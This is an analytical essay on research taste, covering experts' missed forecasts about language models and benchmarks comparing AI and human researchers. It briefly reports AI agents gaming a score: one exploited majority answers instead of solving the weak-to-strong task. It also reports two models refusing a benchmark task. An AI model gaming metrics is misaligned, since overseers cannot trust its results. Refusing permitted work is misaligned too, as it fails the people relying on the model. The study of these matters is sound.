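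The same people's later views on language models are better evidence, because they disagreed even though all of them had backed neural networks when it was unpopular. Sutskever bet on making the models bigger. LeCun expected them to fail at things they soon did. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, argued in a 2019 lecture that deliberate reasoning would need more than larger networks and more data. Hinton thought smarter-than-human AI was decades away until he changed his mind in 2023. They couldn't all have been right, which suggests that being right about neural networks didn't show a general ability to see what a method could become.

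According to *Random Notes from R. W. Hamming, Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, Hamming warned that whatever made someone successful is likely to become counterproductive later. He thought older scientists often continued in a direction that had once been right, and he wanted researchers to change their area about every seven years. His warning may apply to LeCun's loyalty to learning from images, but it doesn't fit Sutskever, who was right to continue in the direction that had worked in 2012.

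### Does a missed forecast show poor taste?

The argument against the researchers who doubted language models needs at least four premises:

1. They predicted that the models would achieve less than they did.
2. They did so because they misjudged the method, and not for some other reason.
3. The evidence at the time supported a better judgement.
4. Judging what a method could become is part of research taste.
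5. Therefore, they had poor research taste.

The first premise is true of Nicholas Carlini and LeCun. For leading researchers as a group, the evidence is much thinner.

LeCun's claim about the table rested on a view of what text contains. Other low forecasts can instead reflect a prize committee's waiting period or doubts about what investors will pay for.

The third premise is weak when applied to a sceptic in 2017. It is much stronger after mid-2020, when the believers were acting on scaling curves that anyone could read, but only for doubts about the loss.

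The fourth premise is partly true. Someone who chooses a five-year project needs to know roughly what rival methods will be able to do in five years, but not in thirty. They often don't need an opinion about methods that have nothing to do with their problem.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that someone misjudged one method, which is one failure of one of the four abilities. To conclude that the person's taste is poor in general, we would also have to assume that people who misjudge a method's future tend to choose bad problems and run bad experiments.

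LeCun is an obvious counterexample to that assumption. Convolutional networks were a good choice of problem and a well-designed solution, and AlexNet, which used them, changed the field. He is a less convincing example of excellent experimental taste without research imagination, since he believed in neural networks through years when most of his colleagues didn't. His imagination may have worked well for one method and badly for another. If that is common, there may be no general ability to foresee what methods will become, only separate judgements that depend on what each person knows and has worked on.

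### When backing the wrong method helps the field

A researcher who works on something that fails may still have made a good choice, because a field can do better when its members don't all work on the most promising idea. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a formal version of this argument in 1990. Suppose there are ten laboratories and two methods, exactly one of which can work. Everyone agrees that the chance is 70% for method A and 30% for method B. A laboratory that works on the right method has a 20% chance of success.

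- If all ten choose A, the chance that somebody succeeds is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 62%.
- If seven choose A and three choose B, it is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8⁷) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 70%.

The three laboratories on method B will probably fail, and their leaders know it. Their work still makes the field more likely to succeed, because an eighth, ninth and tenth attempt at A would add very little. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, Schulman says that researchers everywhere have similar ideas because they read the same papers. He adds that a breakthrough from a new idea needs a perspective that differs from the community's. When Patel asked Sutskever what a million copies of him could achieve, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently".

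This is a good defence of LeCun's decision to work on world models, and even of his advice that other researchers avoid LLMs, which companies already pay thousands of people to improve. It doesn't defend his prediction about the table. The leaders of the three laboratories working on method B can truthfully say that A is more likely to work. If they say that A will never work, their choice of B is still useful, but their forecast is bad.

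In practice, it may be hard to have one without the other, since few people can spend a decade on a method they expect to fail. Sutskever told Patel that in about 2016 he was making aggressive predictions, and even betting on them, but that privately he may have believed them only 50%. If overconfidence helps researchers persist with unpopular ideas, some of the worst forecasters in the field may also be among its most valuable members.

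Good taste also differs from calibration because a few successes can far outweigh all the failures. One researcher might do ten safe projects, each with a 90% chance of producing a result worth 5 points, for an expected total of 45. Another might do ten projects that each have a 10% chance of producing a result worth 100 points, for an expected total of 100, although on average nine of the ten will fail. If the second researcher thought each project had a 50% chance, they would be badly calibrated, but their choices would still be better.

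Sutskever's top-down belief can be reasonable for a similar reason. He points out that an experiment may fail because of a bug, so someone who always trusts the data will abandon some good ideas. Suppose you are 80% sure that an idea is right, that bugs make half of all experiments on right ideas fail, and that experiments on wrong ideas always fail. You should then be 67% sure after one failure, 50% after two, and 33% after three. So it makes sense to continue after one failure, and perhaps after three if success would be valuable enough. But someone who stays 80% sure however many experiments fail can spend years on a wrong idea.

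Neither objection fully excuses the sceptics. If taste means finding the rare idea worth more than all the others together, then failing to notice that language models were such an idea was a very large mistake. Good judgement is also most valuable when deciding what a whole laboratory or field should work on. An excellent experiment on a tool that a general model is about to replace is worth very little, and many people in natural language processing had spent years building such tools.

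How much foresight about the field matters therefore depends on the person's job. The head of a large laboratory who ignored the scaling results after 2020 was neglecting the central question of the job. That question mattered much less for Carlini's security research.

The harm to the field as a whole may be smaller than it seems, because somebody else usually notices a good idea. Patel asked Sutskever how much longer deep learning would have taken without him, Hinton and a few other pioneers. Sutskever guessed about a year, or a modest number of years at most, because graphics cards would have kept improving until anyone could experiment with big networks. This is only a guess, but he had no obvious reason to play down his own importance.

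### Do the four abilities go together?

Measuring them would take a few hundred researchers, including some leading ones, and four tests:

- **Choosing problems:** they rank projects that have funding but no results yet, and someone compares the rankings with the outcomes years later.
- **Designing experiments:** they all work on the same fixed problem. Someone else writes the code, so that a good programmer has no advantage.
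- **Interpreting results:** they read reports of real experiments, some of which contain a hidden mistake, and predict what the next experiment will find.
- **Research imagination:** they give dated probabilities for what several methods will be able to do in five and ten years, including methods that compete with their own.

If people who do well on one test usually do well on the others, it makes sense to talk about research taste as a single thing, and a bad forecast would tell us something about the rest of a person's judgement. A bad forecast wouldn't tell us that if the scores were unrelated.

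The comparison would be difficult because an unreliable test makes related abilities look less related than they are. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Suppose the test of experiment design has a reliability of 0.8, and the test of research imagination has only 0.1 because it contains so few independent questions. Even if the two abilities were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.28, which could be misread as evidence that they have little to do with each other.

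Existing data cover only parts of research taste. The benchmark *TasteVal* (2026) tests experimental taste by keeping the problem fixed and giving the coding to a separate AI system. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied the choice of problems by asking ten AI-safety researchers to judge research proposals. A researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 68% when counting only judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a partner. Even the higher figure shows only that researchers share a preference, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better.

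The best hint about research imagination comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which researchers' eminence made no difference to the dates they predicted for advances in AI. If eminent researchers had much better foresight than others, their predictions would probably have differed. However, the survey can't show whose dates were right.

Old records could supply what a new study would take decades to collect. In *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019*, Carlini (2024) describes a file where he writes down every idea that might make an interesting paper. He often picks his next project from it. Anyone could check which of the ideas later became important, including those he never tried. One person's file can't show whether different abilities are correlated, but funding agencies have received thousands of grant applications in which researchers explain what their method could achieve. Applications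 from the 1990s and 2000s would come from people who believed in neural networks, people who preferred the alternatives, and people whose methods are now forgotten. They wrote these applications before AlexNet, so hindsight couldn't have influenced who was in the sample.

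## How do researchers and AI systems score on tests of research taste?

Nobody has tested the same researchers on all four abilities. Several groups have tested one or two of them, mostly in AI systems, and each had to decide what would count as a right answer. Some used the results of actual experiments. Others asked experts which idea they preferred, checked which ideas the field later published or cited, or looked back at real projects. The choice affects what a score means. For example, a model that always agrees with the experts gets full marks on a test of expert preference, even if the experts are wrong.

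### Running the experiment

The most thorough test is *TasteVal*, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026. It has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. P-Zero keeps these tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers, but it has released one task that it didn't use in the test.

In that task, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's loss, averaged equally across the nine languages. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean training on the same Zulu text four or five times. That may or may not work better than giving Zulu a smaller share. A researcher with good experimental taste finds out quickly,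 and also thinks to check how much of the Chinese text is spam.

Each attempt works like this:

1. The researcher, who may be a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words.
2. A coding agent, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the program and runs it on one H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI. The agent doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote the description, and it may not offer advice.
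3. The researcher reads a report of the results and decides what to try next.
4. The attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. The final score comes from data the researcher has never seen.

P-Zero also had Opus 4.8 act as both researcher and coding agent. The model scored about the same as when the roles were separate, so separating them doesn't seem to make the test understate a model's ability.

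For comparison, P-Zero recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It paid them to read up on their subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and P-Zero measured the models against the best attempt.

P-Zero expresses taste as a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. For a weaker model, the comparison uses the model's own final score. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a model with a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another gets 1.

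| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 therefore did better than the best expert, but the size of its lead is very uncertain because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers often differ between them by factors of ten or more. (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one task, which makes almost no difference to their scores.) The comparison favors the humans, since each model's figure averages six attempts per task while the human figure uses only the best. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

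The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But when models are scored only on the quality of their final solutions, their scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The recent gains seem to be mostly in how quickly models find a good solution.

Each task comes with a fast, reliable score, which suits AI models but which real research problems usually lack. P-Zero made versions of four tasks in which the researcher couldn't see the score or learn how P-Zero calculated it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't try these versions, so we don't know how much worse they would have done. The results are still a reason not to treat 2.30 as a measure of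 research in general.

P-Zero's reading of the transcripts suggests that models are still worse than the experts at judging whether a result is meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which is a serious weakness. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 useless changes tried once each will look almost two points better on average.

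P-Zero also used an AI model to label 540 of the models' chosen solutions by how original they were. Some tuned an existing recipe, others combined published components, and a few modified a component. None contained an invented component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts didn't invent any components either, so this isn't proof that AI can't. Of the experts' solutions, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined components and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent a component, and good research often doesn't need a new one, as with AlexNet, which might well have counted as a combination.

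### Predicting results in advance

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. They removed the results and asked which method did better on more benchmarks.

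After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, GPT-4.1 chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, it did about as well as a coin toss, and so did OpenAI's o3.

Wen and colleagues also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs. Five people voted on each pair, and all five worked on its topic or knew the literature well.

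| | Correct out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best specialist on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | 29 | 64.4% |

The second row favors the specialists because it uses the score of the best person on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, but it is still lower than the model's score. However, the specialists spent only nine minutes on each pair and couldn't try anything out. The gap between their vote and the model's score is seven pairs, which could be due to chance.

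The human score matters for judging researchers who doubted language models. These specialists couldn't reliably tell which of two finished methods in their own speciality had worked better, even when given descriptions of both. If that is normal, it isn't surprising that researchers misjudge what a method will be able to do in ten years, and doing so doesn't make someone unusual among their colleagues.

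Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones, so a model tested on published papers could do well just by recognising which method is new. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older method had won. They also tested it on 35 unpublished ideas that had taken researchers an average of 103 hours each to implement. Excluding ties, it was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

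Newer models can predict the results of experiments better than chance without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Half were meant to improve the program's score and half to make it worse. Five models then predicted the score after each change. The best, Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). They accounted for 94% of the variation on one competition but only 39% on another.

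Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. This pattern depends on picking out the large changes after the results are known, which limits its similarity to the usual complaint that experts underestimate AI progress. A forecaster who can foresee only half of what determines a result should make predictions only about half the size of the biggest changes.

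Starting from the predictions gives a different answer. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change was about 0.8 standard deviations on average, so by this measure its predicted changes were slightly too large. The 0.8 comes from dividing its R² by 0.61, the slope of the line relating its predictions to the results. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four models.

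No people made these predictions, so we can't say whether 0.49 is better or worse than an expert would score. P-Zero's own prediction test also has no human predictions for comparison. In that test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from *TasteVal*. The best model performed about halfway between a simple rule that always repeats the last score and the limit set by random variation.

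Choosing among one's own ideas seems harder. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven new papers about language processing. Each model read a paper, proposed five small experiments and ranked them. It also set a threshold for each experiment and estimated the chance that the result would pass it. Other AI agents then ran 412 of the 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged which experiment in each set of five was the most valuable.

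The experiment a model ranked first was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model wrote first was the favourite about as often, and models tended to rank their experiments in the order they had written them. So the ranking added little or nothing.

The models' probabilities were more useful. Their average squared error was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the usual success rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as well. So the models apparently learned little about how the experiments would turn out from the reading and searching they did to design them.

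The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. AI models assigned all of these labels, and two of those models were also taking the test. No people proposed experiments for comparison. Kanke suggests giving models and people the same limited budget to spend on their own ideas, which would be a much better test of how well they choose than a ranking that has no consequences.

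### Agreeing with experts

Many research proposals can't be scored this way, because they would take months to carry out or because nobody agrees on what success would look like. Baig and colleagues instead built a benchmark from expert preferences. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Opus 4.6, and the model being tested has to predict which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred. The ten researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety.

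The paper gives several figures for how often researchers agreed with each other, and they are easy to mix up:

| Which judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strongly confident ones, after discussion | 68% |
| The same, when the two scores were at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale | 83% |
| The finished benchmark, combining scores from different researchers | 77% |
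| The finished benchmark, when one other researcher had scored both proposals | 83% |

The third row covers fewer than 20 pairs. Baig and colleagues treat 77% as the human score because they could calculate it for 85 of the 92 pairs, whereas the last row covers only 50. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and every other model scored within the range that chance could produce.

People seem to do much better than the models on this benchmark. However, Baig and colleagues built it from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored very differently and felt strongly about. That was a sensible way to get reliable answers, but it means the 77% figure comes from unusually clear cases. The 53% figure is a better guide to how often two safety researchers will agree when they separately read an ordinary pair of proposals.

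Part of the gap may also come from the models misunderstanding the instructions. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, but it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, which everyone was instructed to ignore. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

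Baig and colleagues also recorded the researchers' discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. The most common reason, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Those are disagreements about forecasts, so judging a proposal involves some foresight about the field.

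A preference test can't reward anybody for being right before their colleagues. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that AI models generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The scientists favoured probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones. They came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and machine-learning researchers may be more adventurous. But on a test built from language researchers' preferences in 2018, a model that recommended spending millions of dollars on a bigger GPT-1 would probably have lost marks.

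### Predicting what the field will do

Citations can measure a whole field's opinion instead of ten people's. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. They trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. Given two titles and abstracts, the model picked the more-cited paper 82.7% of the time, and did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training.

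These are the highest scores on any of the tests, but citations are a weak standard for taste. An abstract usually reports that the method worked, so the model is judging a finished result rather than an idea. Seeing the result seems to matter a lot. In late 2025, three of the leading models were given descriptions of 38 reinforcement learning papers with the results removed, and they were poor at predicting which would gather citations fastest. GPT-5.4 may also remember which of the older papers became famous.

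Even a perfect forecast of citations would measure popularity as much as quality. Papers also collect citations because they are on a fashionable topic, have well-known authors or provide a dataset that many researchers need. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model's stated reasons for its choice include "citation momentum". Citations can also take a long time to accumulate. In the early 2000s, a test based on the next two years' citations would have favoured the methods that most of the field preferred to neural networks.

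Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested how closely AI research proposals resembled the papers people went on to publish. They gave six models access to the literature up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, and compared these with papers from 2026. A score of 100% would mean the proposals resembled those papers as closely as the papers resembled one another. The models averaged about 26% for the sources they cited and 18% for their ideas. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but seldom took the same concrete approach.

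The comparison isn't quite fair, because someone who published in August 2026 could read everything from the first half of the year. The unmatched proposals might also have been the best ones, so a low match isn't necessarily bad. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper. That counts against the idea that the unmatched proposals were good ideas that people had missed. But people tend to publish ideas that worked, so the human papers had already been selected for success, unlike the proposals.

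Models' ideas also resemble each other. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave these earlier papers to nine models and asked for a new idea.

| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the study is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
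| The method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

People more often set out to explain something, measure it or find where it fails. The difference is large and appears in every model, so it is probably real, but the instructions may have made it larger by telling the models to look for gaps across the papers. The human figures also come from thousands of different research teams, while each model's figure comes from a single system. One researcher who had to write 11,683 proposals would also repeat themselves. Chen and colleagues show that a field would probably explore less if it handed all its thinking to one model, but they don't show that a model has narrower taste than a person.

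### Judging real research

These tests all use tasks built for the purpose, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on the company's own work. Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the answer. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

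The judge preferred the model's step to the researcher's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview (April 2026). Both models were tested on the same moments, so their scores can be compared with each other. The scores don't show how the models compare with people, because Anthropic chose these moments for the researcher's poor decisions.

The result depends heavily on which moments are chosen. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that figure applies to Mythos Preview, and that every moment in a session resembles one set or the other. The model would then make the better choice more than half the time only if over two thirds of all moments were detours, which seems unlikely for researchers at Anthropic. A model like this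 could still be very useful for a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to follow its advice.

In another project, Anthropic's models did the research themselves. They looked for ways a weak model could train a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method recovered. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after learning from correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

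Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and recovered 97%. Together they worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They also succeeded with many approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, another case of researchers expecting too little, this time of individual experiments.

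The result reflects effort more than taste. The agents worked several times as many hours as the two people, started with the people's methods, and could submit unlimited solutions for scoring. The people had only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Someone with average judgement might do very well with that many tries. P-Zero's compute multiplier avoids this problem because both sides get the same budget.

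People still made some of the important choices. They picked the problem, decided how to score it, and gave each agent a rough direction to start in. When Wen and colleagues left those directions out, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and did worse. Some agents also scored well without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a maths question was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak model.

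The new methods worked less well in other settings. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but 47% on computer code. Another method had recovered 78% on the original problem. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could be chance. They suspect that they adapted it badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to depend on quirks of the models and data the agents had worked with.

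Later work suggests that the original success wasn't due to chance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had similar agents work on ten faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery, and found that the agents' best methods reduced these faults significantly. Like the earlier agents, these had a clear score to aim for, because public benchmarks for such faults already existed.

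### How good is the comparison with people?

The tests cover the four abilities very unevenly:

| Ability | How researchers have tested it | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | By opinion or popularity (Baig and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, Tong and colleagues) | Ten safety researchers, and authors of published papers |
| Designing experiments | By results (*TasteVal*) | 24 experts |
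| Interpreting results | Only mixed with other skills (*TasteVal*, Anthropic) | The same 24 experts, and Anthropic's staff at selected moments |
| Research imagination | Not tested | Nobody |

Predicting which of two methods works better helps with choosing problems and designing experiments. But both methods already exist, so this requires forecasting much less far ahead than research imagination does.

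These comparisons include only 61 people: the 24 experts in *TasteVal*, the 25 language specialists, the ten safety researchers and the two people on the weak-to-strong project. Only the *TasteVal* experts had days to work on a problem and faced the same conditions as the models, so only their score deserves much weight, and about three of them attempted each task. The organisers chose participants for their experience with the subject, not for major awards or very high citation counts. The language specialists, for example, had published an average of 19 papers each, and some had published only two. We therefore know almost nothing about how leading researchers would score.

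None of the groups asked participants what they had once expected of language models, so the results can't show whether people who misjudged the models also design worse experiments. P-Zero could still ask its 24 experts for dated forecasts, but with so few people, only a correlation of at least 0.4 could be distinguished from chance, and a real link could easily be weaker.

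## What do the missed forecasts imply about automated AI research?

Many people at AI companies say that models still lack research taste. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. As long as that is true, AI research isn't fully automated, because full automation includes choosing what to try.

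The missed forecasts are a reason to wonder how long models will lack research taste. Nicholas Carlini didn't expect a next-token predictor to write more than a few coherent paragraphs, and Yann LeCun didn't expect a machine that learned only from text to know what happens to an object on a moving table. If experts were wrong about those limits, perhaps we should give less weight to experts who say that models lack taste.

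Anthropic makes the strongest version of this argument in *When AI builds itself*, which suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models fail at for a while and then acquire. Its examples are explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people believe, and solving riddles about language. Anthropic adds that every ability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve, even hard-to-define ones such as code quality. Because this version relies on a pattern in what models have learned, it would still have some force if no expert had ever made a bad forecast.

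Anthropic also argues that automated research may not need much taste. Big ideas like the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions took 5% of a researcher's time and Claude did the rest instantly, the researcher could direct 20 times as much work, even if Claude had no taste.

The best reply is that each supposed barrier has to be judged separately. Models had millions of jokes and riddles to learn from, and a computer can check their answers in mathematics and programming. But someone who chooses a research problem may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice, and researchers seldom publish failed projects. Anthropic's curve also covers only abilities that somebody has found a way to measure, and foresight about a method's distant future is very hard to measure.

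This reply is stronger for some parts of taste than for others. A company can train a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than any person will ever see, so experimental taste may be fairly easy to teach. A model gets much less feedback on its choice of problems. Anthropic accepts that more data and computing power might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, though it doesn't think progress is likely to stall.

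The claim that models still lack judgement comes from Anthropic. Its leaders include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who expected scale to work when others didn't, so LeCun's mistake about the table is no reason to doubt the claim.

### How much should a bad record change a forecast?

In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that AI research will be automated by a certain date. They then learn that experts have often underestimated language models. How this changes their forecast depends on how likely that record would be if automation happens by the date, and how likely it would be if it doesn't.

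- If the record is twice as likely in the world with automation, the odds become 6 to 7, and the probability rises to 6/13, or about 46%.
- If the record is equally likely in both worlds, the odds stay at 3 to 7 and the probability stays at 30%.

The argument for the first answer is that the old mistakes came from a habit, such as mistaking current flaws for permanent limits, and that claims about taste may come from the same habit. The argument for the second is that models have already learned to write essays and solve hard mathematics problems, so the old forecasts were wrong whether or not models ever acquire taste.

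Experts also expected too much of AI in radiology and in METR's programming trial, which suggests that they tend to overlook practical obstacles. If these overestimates are three quarters as likely in the world with automation as in the world without it, the odds of 6 to 7 fall to 4.5 to 7, or about 39%.

It is tempting to multiply again for every failed prediction. That works only if the failures have separate causes:

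| Number of misses | Each has its own cause | All have the same cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 63% | 46% |
| 5 | 93% | 46% |

In the last column, a single mistake by the forecasters, such as assuming that AI would keep improving at its old speed, caused all five misses, so the last four add no further evidence. Real cases fall somewhere between the columns. If each later miss were only 1.1 times as likely in the world with automation as in the world without it, five misses would raise the forecast to 56%. The surprises on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in the 2022 tournament are probably close to the last column, because those scores tend to rise together.

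If a researcher's forecasts turn out to be unreliable, you should disregard them rather than believe the opposite. Suppose you think automation has a 50% chance, and then an eminent researcher tells you it won't happen. If you believe this researcher says "it won't happen" twice as often about things that don't happen as about things that do, your estimate should fall to 33%. If you later discover that the researcher says it about everything, you should return to 50%, because the forecast was not evidence either way. To go higher, you would need evidence that the researcher says it *more* often about things that do happen than about things that don't, which would be a much stranger kind of error.

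Models' results on tests of taste should usually count for more than either calculation. The claim that models lack taste today already looks partly wrong, since Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert attempts at designing experiments in *TasteVal*. The experts' record matters most for the claim that models will still lack taste in 2030, because that claim is a forecast.

### Did the accurate forecasters see the long run differently?

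The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closest to testing this kind of inference directly. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people's accuracy on short-term questions could show whose long-term views to trust. It scored participants on the 38 questions that had answers and compared the scores with their estimates of several risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

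In this sample, participants who were right about the last few years and those who were wrong had similar views about the long run. This counts against simply adopting the opinions of whoever has been right recently about the rest of the century, because here that method gives no clear answer.

The result is weaker evidence about automated research because the long-term questions were about catastrophes, and someone can expect AI to automate research by 2030 without expecting it to kill anyone. Also, only a few of the 38 short-term questions concerned AI, so a person could score well by being right about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. If luck also had a large effect on the scores, it would have partly hidden any real link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts.

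A closer test would compare people's accuracy on AI questions alone with the dates they give for automated research. In the AI Digest survey, which came close to this, people who gave early dates were about as accurate as people who gave late ones. The tournament will provide more evidence in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

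### Why taste matters when computing power is scarce

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a year, and one in 20 leads to an improvement, so it gets five improvements a year. If AI writes all the code instantly, the laboratory still has chips for only 100 experiments. But if someone can rule out half of the candidate experiments in advance without losing any good ones, one in ten will succeed, and the laboratory will get ten improvements from the same chips. This is why *TasteVal* treats taste as a multiplier on computing power.

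Researchers at AI companies agree that chips would be the main constraint. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. It asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, each as skilled as the original but thinking 30 times as fast, so that the company had 900 times as much mental labour. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast. One said that experiments were already in a queue for chips.

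They disagreed about how much choosing better experiments could help. One thought good researchers already choose well, and that random variation in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Another thought a few experiments are far more useful than the rest, so a laboratory could gain a lot by running more of those. One of them also explained why small experiments can't always replace large ones. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 but may do nothing for GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested the idea only on the smaller model could wrongly abandon it.

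Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario also assumes that the copies have as much taste as the people they replace, so the interviews are about what would happen after automation and provide little evidence about whether it will happen.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, treats research taste as one of the last obstacles to automating AI research. In it, a fictional company automates programming in March 2027. The company then has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. It keeps its human engineers, partly because taste is hard to train when feedback is slow and there isn't much data. Progress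 speeds up again as later models acquire taste.

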